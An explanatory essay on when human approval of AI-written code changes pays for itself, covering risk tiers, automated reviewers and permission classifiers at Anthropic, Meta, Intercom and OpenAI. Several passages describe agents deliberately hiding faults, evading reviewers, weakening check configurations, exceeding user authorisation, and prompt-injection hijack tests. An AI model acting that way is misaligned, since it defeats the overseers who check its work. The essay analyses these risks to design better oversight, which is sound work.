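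In 1986, W. Edwards Deming proposed a simpler version of this rule for factories, which Michel Baudin's blog explains in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (2017). A factory should inspect every part if the share of defective parts exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a defective one, and otherwise inspect none. This is the same as the rule above if the inspector catches every defect and inspection causes no delay. For software, Wagner's *A Model and Sensitivity Analysis of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques* (2006) allows for imperfect detection and credits each check only with the faults that earlier checks missed. Similarly, *p* here counts only the harm that automated checks let through.

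### Three changes that each cost $25 to approve

Suppose a review takes 15 minutes of an engineer's time at $80 an hour, and the wait costs another $5. All the inputs in this table are invented:

| | Documentation edit | Ordinary feature | Database migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm after checks (*p*) | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Cost if it gets through (*H*) | $200 | $5,000 | $500,000 |
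| Expected harm without approval | $0.20 | $100 | $5,000 |
| Benefit of approval at *d* = 0.3 | $0.06 | $30 | $1,500 |
| Benefit of approval at *d* = 0.05 | $0.01 | $5 | $250 |
| Break-even detection rate | 125 (never pays) | 0.25 | 0.005 |

Reviewing a documentation edit costs $25 and would save only 20 cents, even if the reviewer caught every harmful edit. Reviewing a migration would save ten times what the approval costs, even if the reviewer missed 95 per cent of harmful migrations. The size of the harm can therefore matter more than the quality of the review. Better review of migrations is still worthwhile, because raising the detection rate from 0.05 to 0.3 is worth $1,250 per migration, enough to pay for another 15 hours of the engineer's time.

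For ordinary features, whether an approval is worth its cost depends on how good the reviewers are. If they read half of the harmful changes closely and catch about 40 per cent of those, as participants in *Looks Fine to Me* did with silent defects, *d* is 0.2 and each approval loses $5. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) shows that a small change in ability can abruptly switch the best policy from checking to not checking, but a wrong choice near the switching point costs little.

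*p* can also vary widely between changes. Adams and colleagues describe a risk score at Meta that can catch 60 per cent of the changes that cause production incidents by flagging 10 per cent of all changes. If harmful features were equally concentrated, *p* would be 0.12 in the flagged tenth and about 0.009 in the rest. At *d* = 0.3, approval would then be worth $180 for a flagged feature and $13 for any other, so a team should ask for approval only on flagged features.

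The $25 price applies only if the reviewer has time to spare. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) points out that a reviewer who rechecks a reliable module has less capacity for a fragile one. If spending 15 minutes reviewing a feature means that nobody reviews a migration, the feature's approval costs $1,500, the value of the protection the migration lost.

Reviewing every action can let more harm through than reviewing only some. In Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a simulated reviewer is fully reliable for the first 25 agent actions and then steadily less so. When the reviewer checked every action, 57 per cent of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42 per cent when it checked only 64 per cent of all actions. Turan assumed the fatigue instead of measuring it in people, so the simulation only illustrates how this could happen.

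### Better checks and easier reversal

Automated checks are improving quickly, which lowers *p*. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on public code containing human-confirmed bugs. Between February and July 2026, the share of those bugs that the best reviewer reported in its top five comments rose from 47.7 to 71.9 per cent. If a new AI reviewer stopped 60 per cent of the harmful features that currently get past the checks, *p* would fall from 0.02 to 0.008, and a human reviewer would need a detection rate of 0.625 instead of 0.25 to break even.

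*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human review has already stopped being worthwhile. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15 per cent of their hours on it, while agents leave ever fewer faults for them to find. The argument is plausible for ordinary features but much less so for migrations, where *p* would have to fall sixtyfold, to about one in 6,000, before a reviewer with a detection rate of 0.3 stopped being worthwhile. Even with a detection rate of 0.05, *p* would have to fall tenfold.

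Better checks can also lower *d*, because they remove the faults that people find most easily. Suppose a human reviewer would catch 30 of 100 harmful features, including 28 of the 60 with fairly visible faults and two of the other 40. If an AI reviewer stops those 60, the person catches only two of the remaining 40, so *d* falls from 0.3 to 0.05. With *p* at 0.008, the benefit of approval drops from $30 to $2. A calculation that lowered *p* but left *d* at 0.3 would overstate the benefit as $12.

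Some evidence suggests that AI and human reviewers tend to miss the same bugs. The best AI reviewer in the study by Yang and colleagues caught 79.6 per cent of the bugs that people had found before merging, but only 64.2 per cent of those found afterwards. Part of the gap may be because the later bugs were harder to catch. AI reviewers also did considerably worse on one large company's private code, where more of the bugs took knowledge of the project to catch. Human reviewers who have that knowledge may add more there.

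People who see an automated review first can miss the same faults it missed. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed programs with planted faults. They found a median of 50 per cent of the faults whether they started from scratch or from a ChatGPT review, even though ChatGPT's reviews already listed 42 per cent on average. Those who started from a review mostly looked where ChatGPT had pointed and found hardly any other planted faults. The researchers suggest showing the automated review only after the person has submitted their own. The model is long out of date, but people could rely even more on a better one.

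Rarity may also lower *d*. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combines 29 publications on visual search, in tasks such as screening baggage or medical images. It cites experiments in which making targets rarer raised the share that people missed from 10 per cent to between 30 and 40 per cent. People could still tell targets from other items about as well, but they became readier to answer that no target was there. Nobody has shown the same effect in code review, where a reviewer has to reason about the code's behaviour as well as spot things visually.

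Easy reversal lowers *H*. If the team releases a feature to a small group of customers first and rolls it back automatically when errors rise, the cost of a harmful feature might fall from $5,000 to $500. The expected harm is then $10, less than the $25 cost of an approval. For the migration, a tested backup might cut *H* from $500,000 to $20,000. Approval would still be worth $60 at *d* = 0.3, but only $10 at *d* = 0.05. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise recommends matching human oversight to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. However, reversal helps only if someone notices the fault soon enough; a rollback does little if a feature has been leaking customers' addresses for a month.

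### When nobody knows the cost of a failure

*H* is usually the hardest input to estimate. Deming's rule has the same difficulty, since the cost of accepting a defective part is mostly damage to the company's reputation. Wagner tested which inputs mattered most but left out the effects of failures, such as compensation to customers, because there was too little data on them.

An average from past incidents can be badly wrong if a few faults cause most of the damage. Suppose 999 in every 1,000 harmful features cost $1,000 each and the remaining one costs $4 million. The average is about $5,000, as in the table. But a team that has dealt with 100 harmful features has a 90 per cent chance of never having seen a $4 million one. If it hasn't, it would estimate *H* at $1,000 and the expected harm at $20, and wrongly conclude that a $25 approval could never be worth its cost.

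The value of approval also depends on which faults the reviewer catches. A reviewer who caught only the $4 million fault would have a detection rate of 0.1 per cent, yet approval would be worth $80 per feature. One who caught 30 per cent of the cheap faults but always missed the expensive one would save only about $6. When costs vary this much, *d* should be the share of harm that reviewers prevent, not the share of harmful changes they catch.

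A team can get round some of this uncertainty by working out how large *H* would have to be:

*H* = (*c* + *w*) / (*p* × *d*)

At *d* = 0.3, the break-even cost is about $4,200 for the ordinary feature and $83,000 for the documentation edit. The team then only has to judge whether a harmful change could cost more than that on average. A spelling correction could not, but an installation guide with a command that wipes customers' data might, so such a guide belongs with the migrations even though it is documentation.

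### Repeated faults and hidden ones

The rule treats each change separately, but one mistake can appear in many changes. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that AI outputs may be more correlated than people's because they come from shared weights, data and training. Suppose an agent misunderstands the refund policy and repeats the mistake in 40 changes. If a reviewer has an independent 30 per cent chance of noticing it in each change, reading five gives an 83 per cent chance of finding it. The team can then correct all 40, so finding the mistake is worth far more than the *H* of a single change.

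This is a good argument for reading a sample of changes even when approving each one isn't worth the cost. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about errors that spread from one unreviewed action to the next. If errors don't spread, the cheapest policy is to review every action or none. In an example where they do spread, and the harm per action is about a third of the review cost, the cheapest policy is to review about a fifth of actions.

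Reviewers' mistakes can also be correlated. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) notes that people who see similarly few positive cases can develop the same bias, so combining their answers may not cancel it out. Even an independent second reviewer has less left to find. If two reviewers each have a detection rate of 0.3, the second approval on an ordinary feature is worth 0.02 × 0.7 × 0.3 × $5,000, or $21, which is less than it costs, so only the first approval is worth paying for.

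An agent that deliberately hides a fault can choose one that the reviewer is unlikely to notice, so a detection rate measured on accidental faults could be far too high. Approval of the migration is worth its cost at a detection rate of only 0.005, but if the rate for hidden faults were 0.001, approval would be worth $5, less than it costs. A past record of harmless changes is also poor evidence of *p* if an agent behaves well until it has a valuable opportunity to misbehave.

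*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI watches for signs that a model is learning to evade its reviewer. Developers changed the code after 46 per cent of the reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, compared with 53 per cent of its comments on people's pull requests. The researchers consider the reviewer similarly effective on both, but acknowledge that they have no direct measure of evasion. A company should not rely on approval to stop hidden faults, because approval works only if somebody recognises the fault. Limits on what the merged code can access reduce *H* whether or not anyone recognises the fault.

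### Costs and benefits missing from the rule

Reviewers also turn away good changes. If they reject a share *f* of sound changes, and each rejection costs *G* in rework or lost value, approval pays when

*p* × *d* × *H* > *c* + *w* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *G*

At *d* = 0.3, approving the ordinary feature leaves a surplus of $5. Wrongly rejecting 3 per cent of sound features at $200 each would cost $5.88 per feature, more than the surplus. AI reviewers can make this mistake too. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), they missed at most 1 per cent of buggy programs but rejected 14 to 16 per cent of correct ones. Trębacz and colleagues account for false alarms in their formula for deciding whether a review comment is worth making. They accept that their reviewer will miss some bugs in order to keep developers' trust.

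Expecting a review may change how carefully people work. According to Adams and colleagues, authors at Meta keep to higher standards because their peers will look at the code. If *p*₀ is the chance of harm when authors expect no review and *p*₁ the chance when they do, the benefit of review is

[*p*₀ − *p*₁ × (1 − *d*)] × *H*

Suppose authors take less care when they know nobody will review a feature, and the chance that it is harmful rises from 0.02 to 0.025. Then a reviewer with a detection rate of only 0.05 is worth $30 instead of $5. Review could also increase the chance of harm if authors leave the checking to the reviewer. With a coding agent, any extra care would probably come from the developer who runs it and whose name goes on the result.

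*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models how long a reviewer should spend on a draft, assuming that each extra minute is less likely to find a fault than the one before. Suppose a fault takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair if found, and 600 minutes to deal with if it escapes. Checking is worthwhile only if more than about 0.85 per cent of drafts are faulty. The best time to spend is about four minutes if 2 per cent are faulty, and about 16 minutes if 20 per cent are. As the agent improves, a reviewer who spends the best time on each draft needs fewer minutes, but about 0.85 per cent of all drafts still go out with a fault until the agent's own fault rate falls below that level and checking is no longer worthwhile.

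That works only if reviewers know the fault rate. Lijo had AI reviewers check figures in short business briefs, 30 per cent of which contained an error. Reviewers who knew the true rate let no errors through, but those told it was 3 per cent let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of the briefs. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 0.85 per cent, a team would need to check about 352 drafts and find no faults. Lijo did not test people, who may be less influenced by a stated error rate.

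Some benefits of review do not depend on finding a fault. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* cites a 2013 study by Bacchelli and Bird, according to which review can also spread knowledge of the code, keep team members aware of each other's work and produce alternative solutions. A team can add its own estimate of these benefits to the left-hand side of the rule. For the documentation edit, they would have to be worth almost $25 each time, which seems unlikely for a corrected typo. For a feature that two people will have to maintain for years, they could easily be worth $25, provided the reviewer reads the code. Accountability is harder to price. If a contract requires a named person to approve every change, the company has to pay for the approvals even when the rule does not justify them.

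## Letting agents merge low-risk changes

A team can sort changes into risk tiers, each with its own approval rule, so that a corrected typo merges without approval while a change to billing needs approval from two people. The break-even rule supports this, since the same $25 approval was worth the money on a migration but not on a documentation edit.

Several companies now let agents merge low-risk changes, and their published results are good. But most of the figures come from the companies themselves, and it is hard to tell how much of the good results comes from better checks and how much from automating only the easy changes.

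### Precedents from before coding agents

Teams were letting software merge changes long before agents wrote much code. Most projects rely on packages that other people maintain, and bots open pull requests to update those packages to their newest versions. Many teams merge these pull requests automatically once the tests pass.

In *Review is the bottleneck now*, North (2026) explains why such updates suit automation. When North's data-backup company, Rewind, releases a new version of one of its Ruby libraries, every service that uses the library needs a one-line pull request with the new version number. Rewind has already tested the library by then, and a reviewer would learn almost nothing from the number.

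The argument is weaker for outside packages, because one changed line can bring in thousands of lines that nobody at the company has read. Clinton lists poisoned dependencies among the threats that Anthropic's process is meant to stop. The precedent therefore supports automatic merging where someone has checked the source of the change, but it doesn't show that short diffs are safe.

Meta applies the same idea to bulk edits. Adams and colleagues report that when a program follows fixed rules to rename a function in thousands of files, engineers approve the program once and its changes skip individual review. Meta checks each edit written by an AI model, because those edits can vary from file to file.

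A 2019 survey by DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, found that organisations that needed an outside board or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers. DORA found no evidence that this approval was associated with fewer failed changes. Organisations with frequent failures may have added approvals in response, so the survey doesn't prove that approvals slowed them down. DORA recommended review by colleagues instead, so the finding is a good reason to drop approval from outside the team but a poor reason to drop review within it.

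### How the Claude Code team sorts its changes

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues published the process that Anthropic's Claude Code team uses. Claude writes about 90 per cent of the product's code. The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, without any increase in reverts or incidents. If this team ran the online shop, the delivery fix would go through these steps:

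1. Before opening a pull request, Claude runs the tests, the build and a linter, which looks for simple mistakes. A second agent reviews the diff in a fresh context, without the first agent's conversation.
2. The required automated checks run on the pull request, and any failure blocks the merge.
3. Several agents look for bugs in parallel. Other agents vote on each reported bug, and the ones that survive appear on the pull request in order of severity.
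4. A separate review looks for security problems. An open finding from either review blocks the merge.
5. A classifier, a model that judges how risky the change is, sets the number of human approvals at zero, one or two. Some files always need a person.
6. A merge queue runs the checks again on the latest version of main with the change applied.
7. The team releases the change behind a feature flag, a switch that can turn it off without new code. Anthropic's staff use it first, and customers get it gradually. The author and an on-call engineer watch for trouble and can switch off the flag or revert the change.

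According to paddo, the files that always need a person include those for billing, the program that updates Claude Code on customers' machines, and the configuration of the automated checks. Including the configuration is essential because an agent that could change it unaided could weaken the checks meant to stop it.

The delivery fix changes one comparison, but it affects what customers pay, so its line count would be a poor guide to its tier. North points out that a 12-line migration adding an index to a table of 50 million rows can lock the table and take production down, while 3,000 lines of automatically regenerated code may carry almost no risk. Rewind therefore bases its risk grade on what its AI reviewers find.

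The size of a change still affects how well anyone can review it. Cortex's *A practical guide to risk-based code review* cites a SmartBear study of 2,500 reviews at Cisco, in which reviewers found far fewer defects when they reviewed more than 200 to 400 lines in one sitting. Rewind does not let its AI reviewers assess changes of more than about 10,000 lines.

The Claude Code team chose an expensive form of automated review. Cat Wu, who works on the product, told O'Reilly, a technology publisher, that the team had plotted the thoroughness of a review against the share of bugs it found and picked one of the most thorough versions. According to paddo, the team also turns each past incident into a test for the reviewer and drops any change to the reviewer's instructions, tools or model that doesn't raise its score.

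More review is not always better. One pull request went through more than 50 rounds of automated review overnight. The automated reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change.

### Who may count as an approver

The "one human approval" on a Claude Code change can come from the engineer who asked Claude for it, so the team doesn't always require a second person. According to paddo, it never counts an agent's approval as a person's.

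In Claude Approvals, the version of this system that Anthropic sells, a policy file gives each part of the code a number of "seats" for approvers. The author can fill one of them:

| Seats required | Fewest people who may have looked at the change |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, if a bot wrote it |
| 1 | The author |
| 2 | The author and one other person |

Two of the product's settings could surprise a team. If GitHub's rules require one approval, Claude's approving review can count as that approval. Telling Claude to approve changes to certain files does not start a review of them, so Claude could approve a change that no person or agent has checked. To prevent this, the team has to make approval conditional on a passing review. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* also tells teams to use branch protection to require a code owner's approval.

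Before enforcing a policy, a team can run it in observe mode to see what the policy would have decided. At the shop, a few weeks of this might show that the policy treats the delivery price file as documentation.

The agent that prepares a change can be prevented from altering these rules. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) describes a `/ship` command that makes Claude open a pull request and work on failed checks, conflicts and comments for up to seven days. The command will not commit changes to Claude's instruction files or to the folder that holds GitHub's settings, so a person has to commit those. The branch protection and the policy file still determine whether a change is merged.

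### Results from June to September

The number of pull requests merged into Claude Code's codebase more than doubled from June to September 2026, and the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40 per cent. Wang and colleagues give both figures in the post, but not the counts behind them or a separate revert rate for each tier.

The number of reverts can rise even when the revert rate falls. Suppose the team merged 1,000 pull requests in June and reverted 50. If it merged 2,000 in September and the revert rate was 40 per cent lower, it reverted 60. Users may have encountered about as many faults as before, although they also got twice as many changes.

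The figures also do not show that removing human approvals caused the improvement. Anthropic was improving its models and automated reviewers around the same time, and no comparable team kept the old rules.

The volume of changes also limits what human review could have done. In Anthropic's main repository, which is separate from Claude Code's, the number of changes rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 in September. Spending five minutes reading each of 30,000 daily changes would take 2,500 hours a day, the full-time work of more than 300 people.

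### How Anthropic checks its automated approvals

Across the company, Anthropic sorts whole codebases by risk, and some require human approval for every change. For the others, Clinton writes, the company logs each automated approval with the reasons for it, and people review a sample.

A new AI reviewer starts in shadow mode, in which it posts comments for a person to approve until the security team trusts it. The team also tries to get malicious changes past the reviewer, because a reviewer with a good record on ordinary changes could still miss a deliberate attack.

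Anthropic weights its sample towards riskier approvals, which helps find faults but makes it harder to measure how common they are. Suppose 10,000 changes merge automatically. Of these, 1,000 are somewhat risky and have a fault rate of 2 per cent, while the other 9,000 have a fault rate of 0.1 per cent. The overall fault rate is 0.29 per cent. If people check 400 of the risky changes and 100 of the others, they can expect to find about eight faults in 500 changes, or 1.6 per cent. Unless the team corrects for the weighting, it will overestimate the fault rate of its automated approvals more than fivefold.

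### Results at other companies

Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that more than 19 per cent of pull requests in the company's two main codebases merge with no human reviewer. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, splits its automated review among several agents. For example, one checks whether the diff matches its description, and another looks for logical errors. The system does not approve large changes, and any engineer can ask for a human review.

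In a test on old pull requests, the system flagged a one-line change to on-screen text. The engineers assumed the flag was a mistake, but the new text contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the code. A person reading only the diff would have had little chance of noticing the contradiction.

Downtime from breaking code changes fell by 35 per cent while Intercom's deployments doubled, so downtime per deployment fell by about two-thirds. Most of this fall cannot be credited to automatic approval, because four-fifths of pull requests did not merge that way, and the fall came during a company-wide drive, described in Fin's *2×*, to double merged pull requests per employee in research and development.

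Intercom also reports that developers reverted 0.53 per cent of AI-written back-end changes and 5.39 per cent of human-written ones. These rates compare changes by who wrote them rather than who approved them, and people may have kept the hardest work for themselves. The pilot of automatic approval is more direct evidence. It had no reverts in just over 100 pull requests, but a true revert rate of almost 3 per cent could plausibly produce the same result.

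Rewind's system approves about 40 per cent of pull requests, many of them the one-line library updates. It runs more than a dozen specialised AI reviewers, and ordinary code turns their findings into a decision. North puts the average cost at $0.73 per pull request, compared with $20 of an engineer's time in the break-even examples. If an agent wrote the change, a person still has to press the merge button but need not have reviewed the code.

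When people also reviewed changes that Rewind's system had approved, they agreed with it about 99 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people approve most changes anyway and they could see the system's verdict. Rewind had linked no reverts or incidents to these approvals, but its figures cover only one week of trial and one week of live use.

Meta's system, RADAR, had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them by the time of the study by Adams and colleagues. Changes from a routine task given to Meta's agent RACER can merge automatically only if the task has caused no production incidents in the past 60 days. Each change also needs a low enough risk score and a confident verdict from an AI reviewer. A person can still reject an approved change during a set waiting period before it merges. Developers reverted changes that went through RADAR at one-third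 the rate of other changes, and their incident rate was one-fiftieth as high.

Some firms have a person approve every change. At Vycari, the two-founder software company, a founder decides whether to ship each of the agent's fixes. The agent makes a few simple fixes a day, so the founders would save little time by letting it ship them without approval. A company with thousands of changes would save far more, but it would need the monitoring and staff to notice when automation went wrong.

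### Low-risk work may have been safe anyway

Automated merging may look safe because companies choose safe changes for it. *When code review starts looking like test infrastructure* (claudenews, 2026) raises this possibility about the Claude Code team's results, and Meta's figures show how strong the effect could be.

Meta's risk score can flag 10 per cent of changes and catch 60 per cent of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes cause incidents at six times the average rate (60 divided by 10), and the rest at 0.44 times the average (40 divided by 90). Even if every change got the same review, the unflagged changes would cause incidents at less than a thirteenth of the flagged changes' rate. RADAR takes its changes from a narrower and safer group, so selection could explain much of the one-fiftieth figure. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is not causal.

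A company can reasonably answer that a tier is meant to pick out safe changes. If the changes in the tier rarely cause harm, the company doesn't need to know whether they were safe to begin with or the automated reviewers made them so, but it still needs to know which faults a person would have caught. Meta's experts examined each incident and deemed none "to have been detected by a human reviewer", which probably means that human review would not have stopped them. A stronger test would have a person also review a random share of the eligible changes and count the extra faults found.

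### Claude reviewing Claude

paddo points out that every reviewer in the Claude Code team's process is Claude, and a model may miss the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. Extra votes don't help with a fault the model always misses. Suppose each reviewer misses 20 per cent of faults. If five reviewers missed faults independently, only 0.03 per cent would get past all of them. But if half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot that all five share, about 10 per cent of faults would get through.

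Clinton argues that Anthropic's reviewers avoid this because each has a narrow task and its own context. Separate tasks should help, since an agent that checks only for leaked passwords is less likely to overlook one, but they can't supply knowledge the model lacks. Still, copies of a model don't all find the same bugs, so repeating a review can turn up something new. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviewers from the same model shared 52.2 per cent of their combined findings.

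A model from another company would probably help more. In paddo's logs, a second model found a refund that the code counted twice and a flaw that let one user read another's files, both in changes that Claude had approved. But about a quarter of the second model's findings were wrong, and Claude had to filter them out. Of the 29 reviews that found a serious bug, 12 were of one large pull request, so reviews may typically find serious bugs less often than they did in these logs.

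Different models also share some weaknesses. *When Does a Second Model Help?* cites research on more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Rewind tried requiring GitHub Copilot's agreement as a cross-check, but Copilot sometimes replied only that it could not review the change, which held up good pull requests. Rewind now treats Copilot's comments as advice.

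### What independent studies of AI reviewers found

AI reviewers look worse in academic studies than in company blogs. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, looked at agents' pull requests in AIDev that had received comments but no formal decision. Maintainers merged 45.20 per cent of the 281 pull requests on which only bots had commented, compared with 68.37 per cent of the 1,176 on which only people had.

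The researchers conclude that AI reviewers should assist people instead of replacing them. That may be right, but the merge rates are weak evidence for it. A pull request may have only bot comments because no maintainer cared about it, and 20 per cent of the pull requests with only bot comments were still open, twice the share for those with human comments.

Chowdhury and colleagues also judged the bots' comments on 98 of the rejected pull requests. On 60.2 per cent of these pull requests, fewer than about a third of the comments dealt with anything important. The data are from 2025, and the bots included security scanners as well as general AI reviewers. The researchers identified important comments by searching for keywords, so they could have missed useful ones, such as a remark that a discount excludes the wrong customers.

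Tests on programs already known to be correct or faulty suggest that false alarms are now a bigger problem than missed bugs. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* describes a test in which 12 current models reviewed hardware designs written in Verilog. All but one missed at most 3.5 per cent of the faulty designs, but the models rejected between 2 and 59 per cent of the correct ones. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) also found that models tend to reject correct code, and that more detailed instructions could make this worse.

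In a tiered system, a false alarm often means only that a person looks at a change that could have merged without review. A false alarm does more harm if another agent acts on it and breaks working code. paddo suspects that earlier rounds of fixes caused some of the bugs in the large pull request. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) therefore judges a review by whether the final program is more correct, counting both the faults the reviewer fixes and those it introduces.

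### Faults that never lead to a revert

A revert rate misses faults that nobody notices and faults that developers correct without undoing the original change. The Claude Code team's rate is even harder to interpret because its engineers can use a feature flag to switch off a faulty feature without reverting the code. The rate could therefore fall because the team uses flags more often. The team also tracks incidents, which should expose serious faults handled this way, but its post gives no incident figures.

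Blind checks on a random sample of automatically merged changes would find some of the faults that both measures miss.

### A low-risk tier can widen

Each uneventful month makes it more tempting to let more changes through. Meta has already raised the limit on its risk score so that the safest half of changes could qualify, up from the safest quarter. When Anthropic launched its automated reviewer earlier in 2026, it described approval as "still a human call". By November, customers could let Claude approve changes to files they chose.

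Widening a tier is sensible if the checks have improved, but the tier's average incident rate can hide how risky the newly admitted changes are. Suppose the old limit admitted 400,000 changes, which caused one incident per 100,000. A new limit then admits another 100,000 changes, which cause ten per 100,000. The combined rate is 2.8 per 100,000. If changes outside the tier cause 150 per 100,000, the company can still report that the tier's rate is below one-fiftieth of theirs, although the new changes are ten times as risky as the old ones.

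Adams and colleagues report only combined rates for all the changes RADAR reviewed, so the effect of Meta's new limit is unknown. A company should measure the newly admitted changes separately and decide beforehand what fault rate would make it restore the old limit. Meta already does something similar for individual tasks, in that a task that causes an incident can no longer merge changes unaided.

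### A classifier in place of permission prompts

Anthropic also uses an AI model to answer most permission prompts. In auto mode, Claude Code can read files and edit project files without a check. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier, which checks whether the user authorised them.

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the actions that the agent proposes. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't argue its way past the check. It also removes the content of files and web pages, which might contain an attacker's instructions. But without this information, the classifier can't tell whether an agent that proposes to cancel job "abc123" looked up that name or made it up.

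The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, and Anthropic has told it to block when in doubt. The second reasons at length, but only about the actions that the first stage flagged. It can rescue a harmless action that the first stage blocked, but it can never catch a dangerous one that the first stage allowed. Anthropic's results from March 2026 show the trade-off:

| | Ordinary actions blocked (10,000 real) | Overreaching actions allowed (52 real) | Data leaks allowed (1,000 simulated) |
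|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overreaching action goes beyond what the user authorised. Because there were only 52 examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated a vague request as permission. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the branch's history.

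Most blocks would be mistakes if overreaching were rare. If one action in 1,000 overreached, then out of 10,000 actions the classifier would block about eight of the ten overreaching ones and about 40 harmless ones. The agent can usually find another way to do the harmless ones, and the user takes over after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

Later tests gave better results. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89 per cent of dangerous commands. Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a safety company, to attack the classifier. The classifier's miss rate on Apollo's simulated attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent after improvements. These attacks differ from the 52 real cases, so the 7 per cent can't replace the earlier miss rate of 17 per cent.

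In another test, by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack an agent through hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode. Even with permission checks switched off, only 0.09 per cent of attempts against the newest Claude models succeeded on average. The result therefore reflects the models' own resistance more than the classifier's effectiveness.

Anthropic compared real sessions and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3 per cent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of automatic ones. This was not a randomised trial, since users chose their own mode. It also covered only sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data.

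Looking only at flagged sessions could make the two modes appear to differ in safety when they don't. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, ten of which contain serious harm. If the safety system flags those ten and 150 harmless sessions in manual mode, 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions contain serious harm. If it flags the ten and 407 harmless sessions in auto mode, perhaps because the agent works longer and triggers more alerts, the share is 2.4 per cent. To compare the modes fairly, Anthropic would have to assign sessions to them at random and count harm across all sessions.

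OpenAI has a similar system for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stay inside a sandbox and need no approval. A second agent reviews the other 720 and rejects seven. Codex finds a safer route for four of those and asks the user about three, so the user is interrupted three times instead of 720.

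The reviewing agent rejected 90.3 per cent of simulated overreaching actions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that it cannot guarantee safety, because people and other AI models misled it in tests. It also doesn't protect against a model that hides its intentions, which could make a harmful request look harmless or do the damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewing agent doesn't check.
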